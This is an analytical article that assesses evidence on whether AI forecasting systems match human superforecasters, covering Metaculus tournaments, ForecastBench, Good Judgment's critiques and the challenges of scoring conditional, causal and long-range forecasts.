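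Metaculus's surveys of bot makers cover more systems but include little about training. In late 2024, Metaculus found that only one of the 13 successful bots it surveyed used fine-tuning. In early 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the prompts, after a simple template bot running o1 came first among the bots. By that autumn, most serious entrants had access to similar models, and Metaculus concluded from 39 responses that the design of the system around the model now made a much larger difference.

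The spring 2026 survey is the most detailed. Metaculus compared 33 features of the bots with their scores, using up to 42 bots for each. The strongest links were:

| Feature | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Read web pages by scraping them | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 | 0.039 |
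| Pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% by formula | −0.30 | 0.055 |

With 33 features, one or two should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The links may not be causal either, since a team that spends more time on its bot may also pay for a better model. The survey didn't include fine-tuning as a feature, so it can't show whether fine-tuned bots did better. Based on the survey, switching to a stronger model and improving the research seem like sensible first steps.

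### When training pays

The best reason to train a forecaster is to reduce the cost of making a very large number of forecasts. Lightning Rod Labs reports in *Our research* that its newer Foresight v4 beat every frontier model the company tested, at about a sixth of GPT-5's cost per forecast. Mantic reported a larger saving compared with a newer model.

Diversity is a promising reason, but the evidence for it is weaker. Turtel and colleagues found that models trained on different scoring rules could be similarly accurate but make different kinds of errors. The log-trained model was less erratic, while the Brier-trained model made better use of information. A developer might therefore build a varied ensemble by training one model several times with different rewards. Turtel and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble, and copies of one model probably share many mistakes.

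Training for accuracy alone is harder to justify. It clearly improves the trained model, but developers usually can't train the strongest models because the companies that own them don't release the weights. AlphaBet's training brought GLM-4.5-Air level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one test, but it still scored below Sonnet on the other. Someone who needed only a few hundred forecasts could have paid for Sonnet and had that accuracy immediately. Training for accuracy makes more sense when the developer already has good research tools and can train an open model close to the frontier, or when the questions depend on private data that can't be shared with an outside model.

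## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

The March post's claim about superforecaster-level accuracy covers top AI forecasters in general, whether or not they were trained to forecast, and Thinking Machines Lab cited only the Polymarket article as evidence. Other evidence at the time was mixed. Mantic had recently finished fourth in the Metaculus Cup, but when Metaculus last compared leading bots with its Pro Forecasters, in spring 2025, the bots had lost by their widest margin yet.

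Three sets of results now allow a better test, each with a different group of people. The Cup is open to anyone, Metaculus's FutureEval series compares bots with ten Pro Forecasters, and ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters.

### The Metaculus Cup

Mantic has finished in the top ten of every Cup it has entered. In the table, "regular entrants" are those who forecast more than 75% of the questions.

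| Cup | Entrants | Regular entrants | Mantic's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | about 550 | 51 | 8th |
| Autumn 2025 | about 540 | 42 | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | top ten |
| Summer 2026 | over 600 | not published | 1st or 2nd |

In the last Cup before Mantic entered, the best bot, which Metaculus built on OpenAI's o1, finished 25th. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from Preseen came third. In July, according to Alexander, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Two AI systems then finished ahead of every human, and Thinking Machines Lab says one of them was Mantic's.

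The number of entrants makes these rankings look better than they are, because many people answer too few questions to have much chance of ranking highly. In spring 2026, a simple Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it was also 33rd among the 54 regular entrants, so most of its serious competitors beat it. Mantic's fourth place in autumn 2025 put it ahead of 99% of entrants, but only about 42 people and bots were serious competitors. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of humans and AI, also warned that most of the contestants in summer 2025 were amateurs and that there were only 60 questions, as quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

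With so few questions, luck matters a lot, and Mantic's results in another tournament show roughly how much. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 bot tournament, where Mantic had an average peer score of 16.0 over about 293 questions, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 20.3. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 37 points per question. Over 50 questions, the standard deviation of Mantic's total would be 37 × √50, or about 260 points.

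The gaps at the top of the Cup are smaller than that. On 20 August 2026, shortly before the summer Cup ended, the leaderboard de Neufville published had the bot laertes first with 661 points and Mantic fifth with 533. Two humans were ahead of Mantic, which overtook both by the end. The estimate of 260 points may be too high for the Cup, because the Cup averages each score over the time a question is open. Strong forecasters also tend to gain and lose on the same questions, which reduces the luck in the gap between them. Even so, 50 questions are too few to reliably separate first place from fifth.

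The turnover between seasons suggests the same thing. Four entrants, two of them human, were in the top ten both in the spring Cup and partway through the summer one. If the order among the 54 regular entrants were pure chance, about two would have made the top ten both times. One of Preseen's bots fell to 40th place.

Mantic's record over four seasons is therefore better evidence of skill than the one season in which it beat every human. A regular entrant of average skill has about a 1 in 5 chance of making the top ten in any season, and about a 1 in 600 chance of doing it four seasons in a row. Mantic is very likely better than most regular entrants, but these results don't show that it is better than the best of them.

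Some of its success may also come from the Cup rewarding forecasters who update promptly, since an AI system can check the news on every question all day. De Neufville says Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. A client would benefit from this too, but it lets an AI system outscore people whose judgment is equally good or better. De Neufville compares the Cup results to exhibition matches, and doesn't think they prove that AI forecasters are as good as humans.

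The Cup results are weak evidence about whether Mantic's training works. Mantic achieved both 2025 results without fine-tuning. By March 2026, it had its trained version of gpt-oss-120b and was training models on numerical and multiple-choice questions, so it could have used a trained model in either of the 2026 Cups. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't describe the summer entry in the November post. Even if that entry included a trained model, training might not explain its result, because Mantic had already come fourth without one and the general-purpose models available to it had improved a great deal since then.

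### Pro Forecasters against bots

Metaculus designed its FutureEval comparisons to be fairer. In spring 2026, it gave ten Pro Forecasters a random sample of the questions from its bot tournament, and 99 of these produced usable results. The Pros had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus scored only the forecasts standing when each question closed, so constant updating didn't help.

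Metaculus picked the ten best bots based on the questions that the Pros didn't answer, which prevented a bot from getting onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. The head-to-head scores are negative when the Pros did better:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
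| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

The last interval is a calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for summer 2026.

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first year. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, they gained 18.8 points on the Pros, about four times the standard error and far too much to be luck. The probability they gave to what happened went from about 18% below the Pros' to about 1% below. Better models are a likely reason. Among the bot makers outside Metaculus who answered its spring survey, the ten with the highest scores all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

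The two teams also disagree less than they used to. The intervals imply that the gap between their scores on a single question had a standard deviation of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and about 18 in spring 2026. This gives less reason to suspect that the average gap is near zero by luck.

The further change from spring to summer 2026, from −1.25 to −0.26, is well within the noise (p = 0.784).

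### Why a high p-value doesn't prove equality

The summer gap is consistent with the two teams being equally good, but also with the bots being a little worse. Suppose the bots' true score is −5, a gap about as large as the improvement Mantic got from its March training. The summer comparison had a standard error of about 3.2 points, so Metaculus would find a significant difference only about a third of the time, even though the Pros really were better.

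Showing that the teams are equal for practical purposes requires deciding how large a gap would matter and ruling out anything larger. If the true gap was the same in both 2026 seasons, combining them puts the Pros ahead by an estimated 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from about 4.1 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. That rules out a 5-point lead for the Pros, but not a lead of 2 or 3 points. With the variation seen in spring, Metaculus would need about 640 shared questions, over six times as many as it used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap.

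The average also doesn't show how often each side won. In spring 2026, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each question were a coin toss between equal teams, a split this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The Pros may have won more questions simply because they made bolder forecasts, since slight overconfidence produces the same pattern.

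### Individual Pros still lead

The individual rankings look better for the humans. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together on the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026. In summer, they took six of the top ten, including the top four.

Individual Pros beat nearly all the bots, but the teams were almost level. One explanation is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts and arguments, so each Pro's forecast already reflected some of what the group knew. Combining those forecasts would add little. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could cancel out more of their individual mistakes. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

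Adding more bots to a team can make its forecasts worse, though. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the top-ten team of 2024, because the pool included so many weak bots that the median forecast was no longer good. Only a carefully selected team of the best bots nearly matched the Pros.

Mantic came fourth of 173 in the full spring bot tournament. On the 99 questions shared with the Pros, it averaged 12.9 peer points, less than any of the ten Pros, whose averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. It trailed the average Pro by about 10 points, so it typically gave what happened a probability about 9% lower, for instance 64% where the Pro gave 70%. The 95% interval for Mantic's average ran from 4.7 to 21.1, so some of the shortfall could be luck.

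This is hard to reconcile with the Cup, where Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in autumn 2025. Compared with the Cup, FutureEval would favor the Pros, because they could discuss the questions and Mantic couldn't gain anything by updating after the close. Mantic may also have entered different systems in the two competitions. Wilson's main findings don't include Mantic's individual score for summer 2026, so it's unclear whether its system has caught up since.

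The bots' performance may also depend on the type of question. In spring, they scored −2.51 on 63 yes/no questions and −5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on the numerical ones. A year earlier they had lost badly on all three types. Mantic trained its November agent mainly on numerical questions, but the spring set had only 27 of them, and Wilson advises against reading much into the breakdown.

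Software also has an advantage on numerical questions that is unrelated to forecasting skill. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can raise its score by submitting a distribution with hundreds of spikes at the whole numbers and nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". A person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same. Metaculus changes the format of these questions when it notices the problem.

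### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly issues a new round of 500 ForecastBench questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates using sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, which the Institute takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

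The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions suit language models because they mostly involve looking up past data and working out how often something happens.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how it does this for market questions, using the benchmark's published code. The code subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due:

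adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. To get the Brier Index, where higher is better, the code adds back the market's average Brier score over all questions, C, and rescales:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. On those questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, so the adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding C, which is 0.0769, gives 0.0596, so the index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. The overall ranking gives equal weight to the indexes for market questions and dataset questions.

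### The parity finding

On 16 July 2026, the Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. The best was from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. According to Lightning Rod Labs, the superforecaster median still ranked first overall ten days earlier. Cassi's system was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone.

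The evidence is stronger for dataset questions. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on them by May. In July, a preliminary leaderboard that scores only this type of question ranked 17 entries above the superforecasters. The top three came from Torchcast, which combines models it has trained itself with commercial ones.

In the overall comparison, the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. As with the Pros, these values don't prove equality, because a p-value of 0.14 would be quite common even if an AI system were somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters. The Institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

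Dominus's figures show how uncertain the comparison is on market questions. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, so Cassi was ahead by 0.0047. The intervals around the two scores imply a margin of error of about ±0.024 on that difference, so the superforecasters could be ahead of Cassi by more than their lead over the market, or well behind Cassi.

The humans and the AI systems have also never answered the same market questions. The humans faced a set from July 2024, while Cassi's entry dates from May 2026. The comparison works only if prediction markets were equally accurate in both periods. If they became more accurate over those two years, as more money and more AI systems entered them, beating the market by the same amount would now take more skill. Dominus checked whether the humans had an easier mix of questions, measured by how close the market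 prices were to 50%, and found that the mix made almost no difference.

In November, Alexander concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The best estimates reasonably support "equal", but neither source shows that AI forecasters are better. Less than two weeks later, the Pros again came out slightly ahead in Metaculus's summer results.

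### What market prices add

The price that ForecastBench entrants see for each market question dates from ten days before the forecasts were due, and the benchmark measures how much they can improve on it. Dominus calculated the index that someone would get by simply submitting it. The figures are from 10 and 11 August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
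| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't shown the market price, and they were less accurate than the price when they were shown it. Of 527 AI entries and human groups with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price they saw. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better than the price. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

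The table also shows why index values from different dates aren't comparable. In April, the superforecasters' index was 80.3 and the leading AI's was 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the average difficulty of the benchmark's questions had risen by 37%, though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Comparing the superforecasters' April index with Cassi's August index would wrongly suggest that Cassi was still well behind.

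### Good Judgment's objections

The most detailed criticism of the parity finding comes from Good Judgment. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its points are good.

Good Judgment's main complaint in *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the Institute's announcement, is that the human baseline is two years old. AI systems keep improving, while the superforecasters' scores come from a single day in July 2024. The Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. But the baseline's age alone doesn't show which way the comparison is biased. There is no particular reason to think unaided superforecasters have become much better since 2024. Superforecasters could have improved by using AI, and de Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis.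 But then the comparison would be between AI systems and people working with AI.

Good Judgment's related and more serious complaint is that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally, they discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company cites experiments from the original Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. The Institute's use of the median of 39 forecasters partly answers this complaint, since combining forecasts provides some of the benefit of a group, but it doesn't let one forecaster point out a fact that everyone else has missed.

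The FutureEval results are helpful here because the Pros did discuss the questions, and they forecast at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's results in support of its position, quoting a statement that Pros had led in every competition "by a large margin". That was a reasonable summary of the results up to 2025, and *FutureEval*, a Metaculus research update from spring 2026, reported that the Pros were still ahead in every comparison to date. But their lead was much smaller in 2026 than in earlier years, and the spring 2026 results, which Metaculus published in September, made the "large margin" out of date. The evidence is also indirect, because the Pros aren't the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters.

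Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points to GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Copying can't fully explain Cassi's result, because a pure copier would have scored 70.9 and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. Among the leading anonymous AI entries, though, as many as 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecast will often be close to the price. Still, it makes a high rank on ForecastBench weak evidence of how a system would do on questions with no market, which are the ones where a client most needs a forecaster.

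Good Judgment supports this objection with a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. According to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve cut rates, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%.

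This example is less impressive than it sounds. A forecast of 92% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by forecasting 100%, and would have received the worst possible score if they had been wrong. The Federal Reserve usually makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered only about a dozen, and it included just one AI system. The example is still a useful illustration of a system that depends on the market and can't improve on it.

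Good Judgment also argues that two of the Institute's example market questions are really dataset questions, because a forecaster can largely answer them with sports or climate statistics. The two examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus also found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most of those outcomes were nearly settled before anyone forecast them. Both points weaken the Institute's case that market questions test judgment about novel events.

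The last objection is that the evidence comes mostly from short-term forecasts. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's questions for bots are all short-term, and much the same is true of the parity finding. Cassi's entry was about two months old when the Institute announced the result, so only forecasts of up to about two months can have counted. The human score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because 33 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, including the longest-range ones, still hadn't resolved two years later. So the results don't support any claim about forecasts a year or more ahead, or about several other kinds of question that clients ask.

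Good Judgment adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it describes the sample as small and hasn't published the results. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with a prediction market. The superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the November midterm elections had an average Brier score of 0.086 across 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These figures assumed that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

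Sixteen races on one night provide far fewer than sixteen independent tests. The Democrats did well nationally, and the superforecasters had been more confident than Polymarket in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, all of whom won. A single correct belief about the national mood could explain most of the superforecasters' lead. The result is consistent with their small lead over the market on ForecastBench in 2024, which suggests that they still have an advantage. But the comparison didn't include an AI system, so we can't tell whether one would have done as well.

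New results should settle some of this. The Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with a range of values. Metaculus is running another Cup until 1 January 2027. Good Judgment expects the Institute's new round to repeat the old mistake, because another one-time comparison will also go out of date. It would prefer a continuous public competition with regular updates, several time horizons and questions chosen by decision-makers. The organizers would need to decide whether to let the human teams use AI. If the teams could use it, the competition would measure what people add to AI forecasts, which may be more useful to Good Judgment's clients now that the company uses AI in much of its own work.

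## Conditional, long-range and large-scale forecasts

AI forecasters now roughly match professional humans on tournament questions, which are mostly about single events in the next few months. Mantic has more ambitious uses in mind. The opening chart of Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) shows one, in which Mantic's agent forecast the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every S&P 500 company under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. The agent made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't, for a total of about 100,000 forecasts.

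An investor could use such a chart to see which holdings are most exposed to an event such as a trade war. But the demonstration shows only that Mantic can produce these forecasts, not that they are accurate. Most companies won't report their 2027 results until early 2028, and the test of the agent's accuracy covered ten weeks at most.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander argues that researchers now need to learn how AI forecasters' performance declines on less traditional questions, including conditional forecasts, causal forecasts and forecasts of AI progress. Mantic's demonstration arguably involves all of these, since the 2027 revenue of many technology companies depends on how fast AI improves.

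### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what a client should expect on learning that A has happened, while a causal forecast estimates the difference A makes. Learning that A has happened can raise the probability of an outcome even when A itself lowers it.

Suppose the scenario is that the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates sharply, and the company is a retailer. There is a 20% chance of a recession. The Fed cuts sharply in 80% of recessions and 10% of other years. The retailer takes in $100 billion in a normal year and $90 billion in a recession, and a sharp cut adds $2 billion either way. All these numbers are invented.

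| | Probability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, sharp cut | 16% | $92 billion |
| Recession, no sharp cut | 4% | $90 billion |
| No recession, sharp cut | 8% | $102 billion |
| No recession, no sharp cut | 72% | $100 billion |

Expected revenue is (16 × 92 + 8 × 102) / 24 = $95.3 billion if the Fed cuts sharply, and (4 × 90 + 72 × 100) / 76 = $99.5 billion if it doesn't. The conditional forecast is about $4.1 billion lower with a cut, even though the cut itself raises revenue by $2 billion. The forecast is lower because learning of a sharp cut raises the probability of a recession from 20% to 67%.

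An investor deciding what to do with the shares after a cut needs the conditional forecast, but a retailer needs the causal one to decide whether to lobby for a cut. Thinking Machines' description of the demonstration fits either kind of forecast, and the agent may have produced conditional forecasts for some scenarios and causal forecasts for others.

The experts Alexander spoke to suggested building causal forecasts out of conditional ones. In the example, the forecaster would add the recession as a second variable. Comparing a cut with no cut then gives the correct $2 billion, whether both cases assume a recession or both assume none. Ten yes/no variables would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, which is too many for people to work through, but Alexander thinks an AI might handle them for only a somewhat larger bill. Studying one scenario for the whole S&P 500 would take about a million forecasts,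 ten times as many as in Mantic's entire demonstration.

Choosing which variables to include is harder than running the branches. Leaving out the recession gives an answer with the wrong sign, but including something that the cut changes, such as how much shoppers borrow afterward, would hide part of the effect. Noise is also a problem. If the agent's revenue forecasts vary randomly by 2% from run to run, the difference between two of them varies by about 2.8%, which is more than the effect in the example. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this method, but he doesn't know of any studies that test how well it works.

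### Scoring the branch that happened

The usual way to score a pair of conditional forecasts is to wait, discard the one whose condition didn't come true, and score the other. This is still a proper score. The expected total is

P(A) × (expected score of the "if A" forecast when A happens) + P(not A) × (expected score of the "if not A" forecast when it doesn't),

and each forecast appears in only one term, so the forecaster does best by being honest in both.

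By this method, half of Mantic's 100,000 forecasts will be scorable in 2028. Those 50,000 forecasts concern only about 1,000 outcomes, so they provide less evidence than forecasts of 50,000 separate outcomes would. If a typical scenario has a 10% chance, only about five of the 50 will happen. For the other 45, the scores will cover only the "doesn't happen" forecasts, which should be close to the company's baseline anyway, so the evidence on whether the agent understands the scenarios would come from about five events.

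The scores also won't test causal claims. An agent that understood the interest-rate example causally would average over the original chance of a recession and forecast $100 billion with a cut. It would tend to score worse than an agent that forecast $95.3 billion.

Short-range conditional questions would provide evidence much sooner. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Models have improved a lot since then. The experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expected the Institute's new benchmark to measure this better within a few months.

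### Checking forecasts against each other

Some mistakes are detectable before anything happens. If the forecasts are averages, then

baseline = P(A) × (forecast if A) + P(not A) × (forecast if not A).

For the retailer, this is 0.24 × 95.3 + 0.76 × 99.5 = $98.5 billion. The baseline must always lie between the two branches. Mantic's chart colors forecasts above a company's baseline blue and those below it red, so two blue bars for the same company, quantity and scenario would be a contradiction. (Medians can break this rule without any mistake.)

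Rearranging the equation gives a stronger check:

P(A) = (forecast if not A − baseline) / (forecast if not A − forecast if A).

Each company's forecasts therefore imply a probability for the scenario, and it should be the same for all 500. If the airline forecasts imply 10% and the bank forecasts imply 60%, some of them must be wrong. Forecasts for companies that the scenario barely affects would imply erratic probabilities, so a tester should give them little weight.

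This check doesn't distinguish conditional forecasts from causal ones. Purely causal forecasts for the retailer would be $100 billion with a cut and $98 billion without one, and these also average to $98.5 billion.

Central banks have a similar problem because they publish scenarios without probabilities alongside overall forecasts with probabilities. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) treat each scenario as a conditional distribution and look for weights that make the scenarios consistent with the overall forecast. Mantic could do the same, although its scenarios may overlap, in which case their probabilities needn't add up to 1.

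In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) developed a more general test. They treat a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculate the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% for between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for between −1 and 1. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 78.33%. Someone who bought the two narrow bets and sold the wide one, each paying $1, would make about 3.3 cents whatever the share did.

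Of the 15 models tested, the version of gpt-oss-120b that Mantic trained in March was the most coherent. On average, changing each of its probabilities by no more than 0.2 percentage points would have removed the contradictions. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, needed changes of up to 20 points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Their other results are less encouraging for scenario forecasts. With gpt-oss-120b, adding either a news headline or questions that linked two shares made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Mantic's agent reads a lot of news and answers thousands of linked questions, so its forecasts need a similar coherence check. Passing wouldn't show that they were accurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly coherent.

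### Testing causal forecasts

To score a causal forecast, a tester needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) studies five policies affecting crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese social network Weibo. For each policy, it uses a statistical model of the period before the change to project what activity would have been without it. The right answer was "increase" if actual activity was more than 20% above the projection, "decrease" if it was more than 20% below, and "stable" otherwise. Language models and 12 people familiar with the fact-checking system answered the same 40 questions.

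These answers depend on the projections being accurate. If something else changed on Weibo in the same week, the method would attribute its effect to the policy. The 40 questions also cover only five policies, and the researchers set the 20% threshold after seeing how it would divide the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids projections by using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. A tester can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, directly observing what happens with and without the change. Alexander thinks the gaps in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in the game and the real world. That is plausible when a model fails because it doesn't grasp the concept of a conditional or causal question. But a model could pass the test in Freeciv and still know too little about how a tariff affects a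 carmaker.

### Forecasts a year or more ahead

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that long-range forecasters get little feedback, and that habits that help over weeks, such as expecting things to change slowly, may hurt over years.

Mantic's November agent had the same problem in training, because Inkling 2 Small's recent knowledge cutoff left too little time for long-range questions to resolve.

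Most published tests on company results use far shorter forecast horizons. Mantic backtested its forecasts of quarterly revenue for 46 S&P 500 companies, made two days before each earnings call, when the quarter was over but the results had not been announced. For Comcast's second quarter of 2025, Mantic's forecast was off by 1.64% and the two analyst consensus figures by 1.65% and 1.67%. The page reporting these results labels Mantic's forecast the best, but it was only about $3 million more accurate than the closer consensus figure, on revenue of $30 billion.

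*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Samaya's forecasts of companies' quarterly earnings were more accurate than analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50. This is also less impressive than it sounds, because about three quarters of S&P 500 companies typically report earnings above the consensus estimate. On companies like these, someone who always guessed slightly above the consensus would beat it about 37 times out of 50.

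FutureSearch (2026) reports a rare one-year test. It forecast the revenue and margins of every S&P 500 company on 5 August 2025 and sold the forecasts publicly that month, so it can't have changed them afterward. A simulated portfolio based on the forecasts, with equal amounts bet on some companies and against others, had gained 27.5% by 10 August 2026, compared with 23.5% for the S&P 500.

The portfolio tended to move about half as much as the market, so part of its gain came from a good year for shares. FutureSearch puts the return not explained by the market at 10.9%. Its published figures imply that this unexplained return varies by about 13 percentage points a year, so a portfolio picked without skill would do this well about one year in five. The result is encouraging but weak evidence of skill, and it measures stock-picking. A better test for Mantic's purposes would compare the forecasts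 with the revenue the companies later reported.

For even longer-range questions, the best available check is often whether forecasters agree. Alexander asked for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7%, Preseen's 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5–10%. They could all be making the same mistake, especially as the two AI systems may rely on similar models.

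The accuracy of long-range forecasts also depends on their subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Mantic's scenarios are geopolitical and economic.

Technical forecasts have also failed badly. Alexander says that this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. AI has since solved one. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were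 slightly too optimistic. These misses aren't independent, since one wrong belief about the pace of AI could explain most of them. Some experts told Alexander that there is no special problem. But the same belief could make an agent's 2027 forecasts too low for every chipmaker.

A list of scenarios can also leave out the one that matters. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% included the event that later moved markets. Fifty scenarios should cover more than a typical outlook. If the agent is cheap to run, a client can also add a scenario as soon as somebody thinks of it, which may be more useful than the original list.

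### Comparisons with market prices

Prices on busy prediction markets are hard to beat. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. Those errors give a good forecaster some room to beat the price.

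Human superforecasters may have beaten Polymarket at forecasting central-bank meetings. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that they averaged a score of 0.102 across 25 meetings, compared with 0.126 for Polymarket, where lower is better. They were also ahead on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but forecasts for the same meeting share an outcome, so the sample is effectively 25 meetings. Good Judgment ran the comparison itself.

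The evidence for AI is weaker. On ForecastBench, no AI entry was demonstrably better than the market price it was given. Mantic has published a backtest against Polymarket, but Thinking Machines cites it in the November post only for its estimate of how few interesting questions the major markets offer. The agent's 200 test questions include some from Polymarket and Kalshi, but the main comparison is with other models' forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the agent beat the market prices.

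One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. With fair bets and no skill, the chance of that is at most about 1 in 57,000 (35 in 2,000,000), so luck is an unlikely explanation if the account is accurate. But the profits could have come from speed, with the AI finding hundreds of small mispriced markets before anyone else did. The founder said he couldn't repeat it because the easy money had gone. People who lose money are also less likely to tell their stories. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the midterms.

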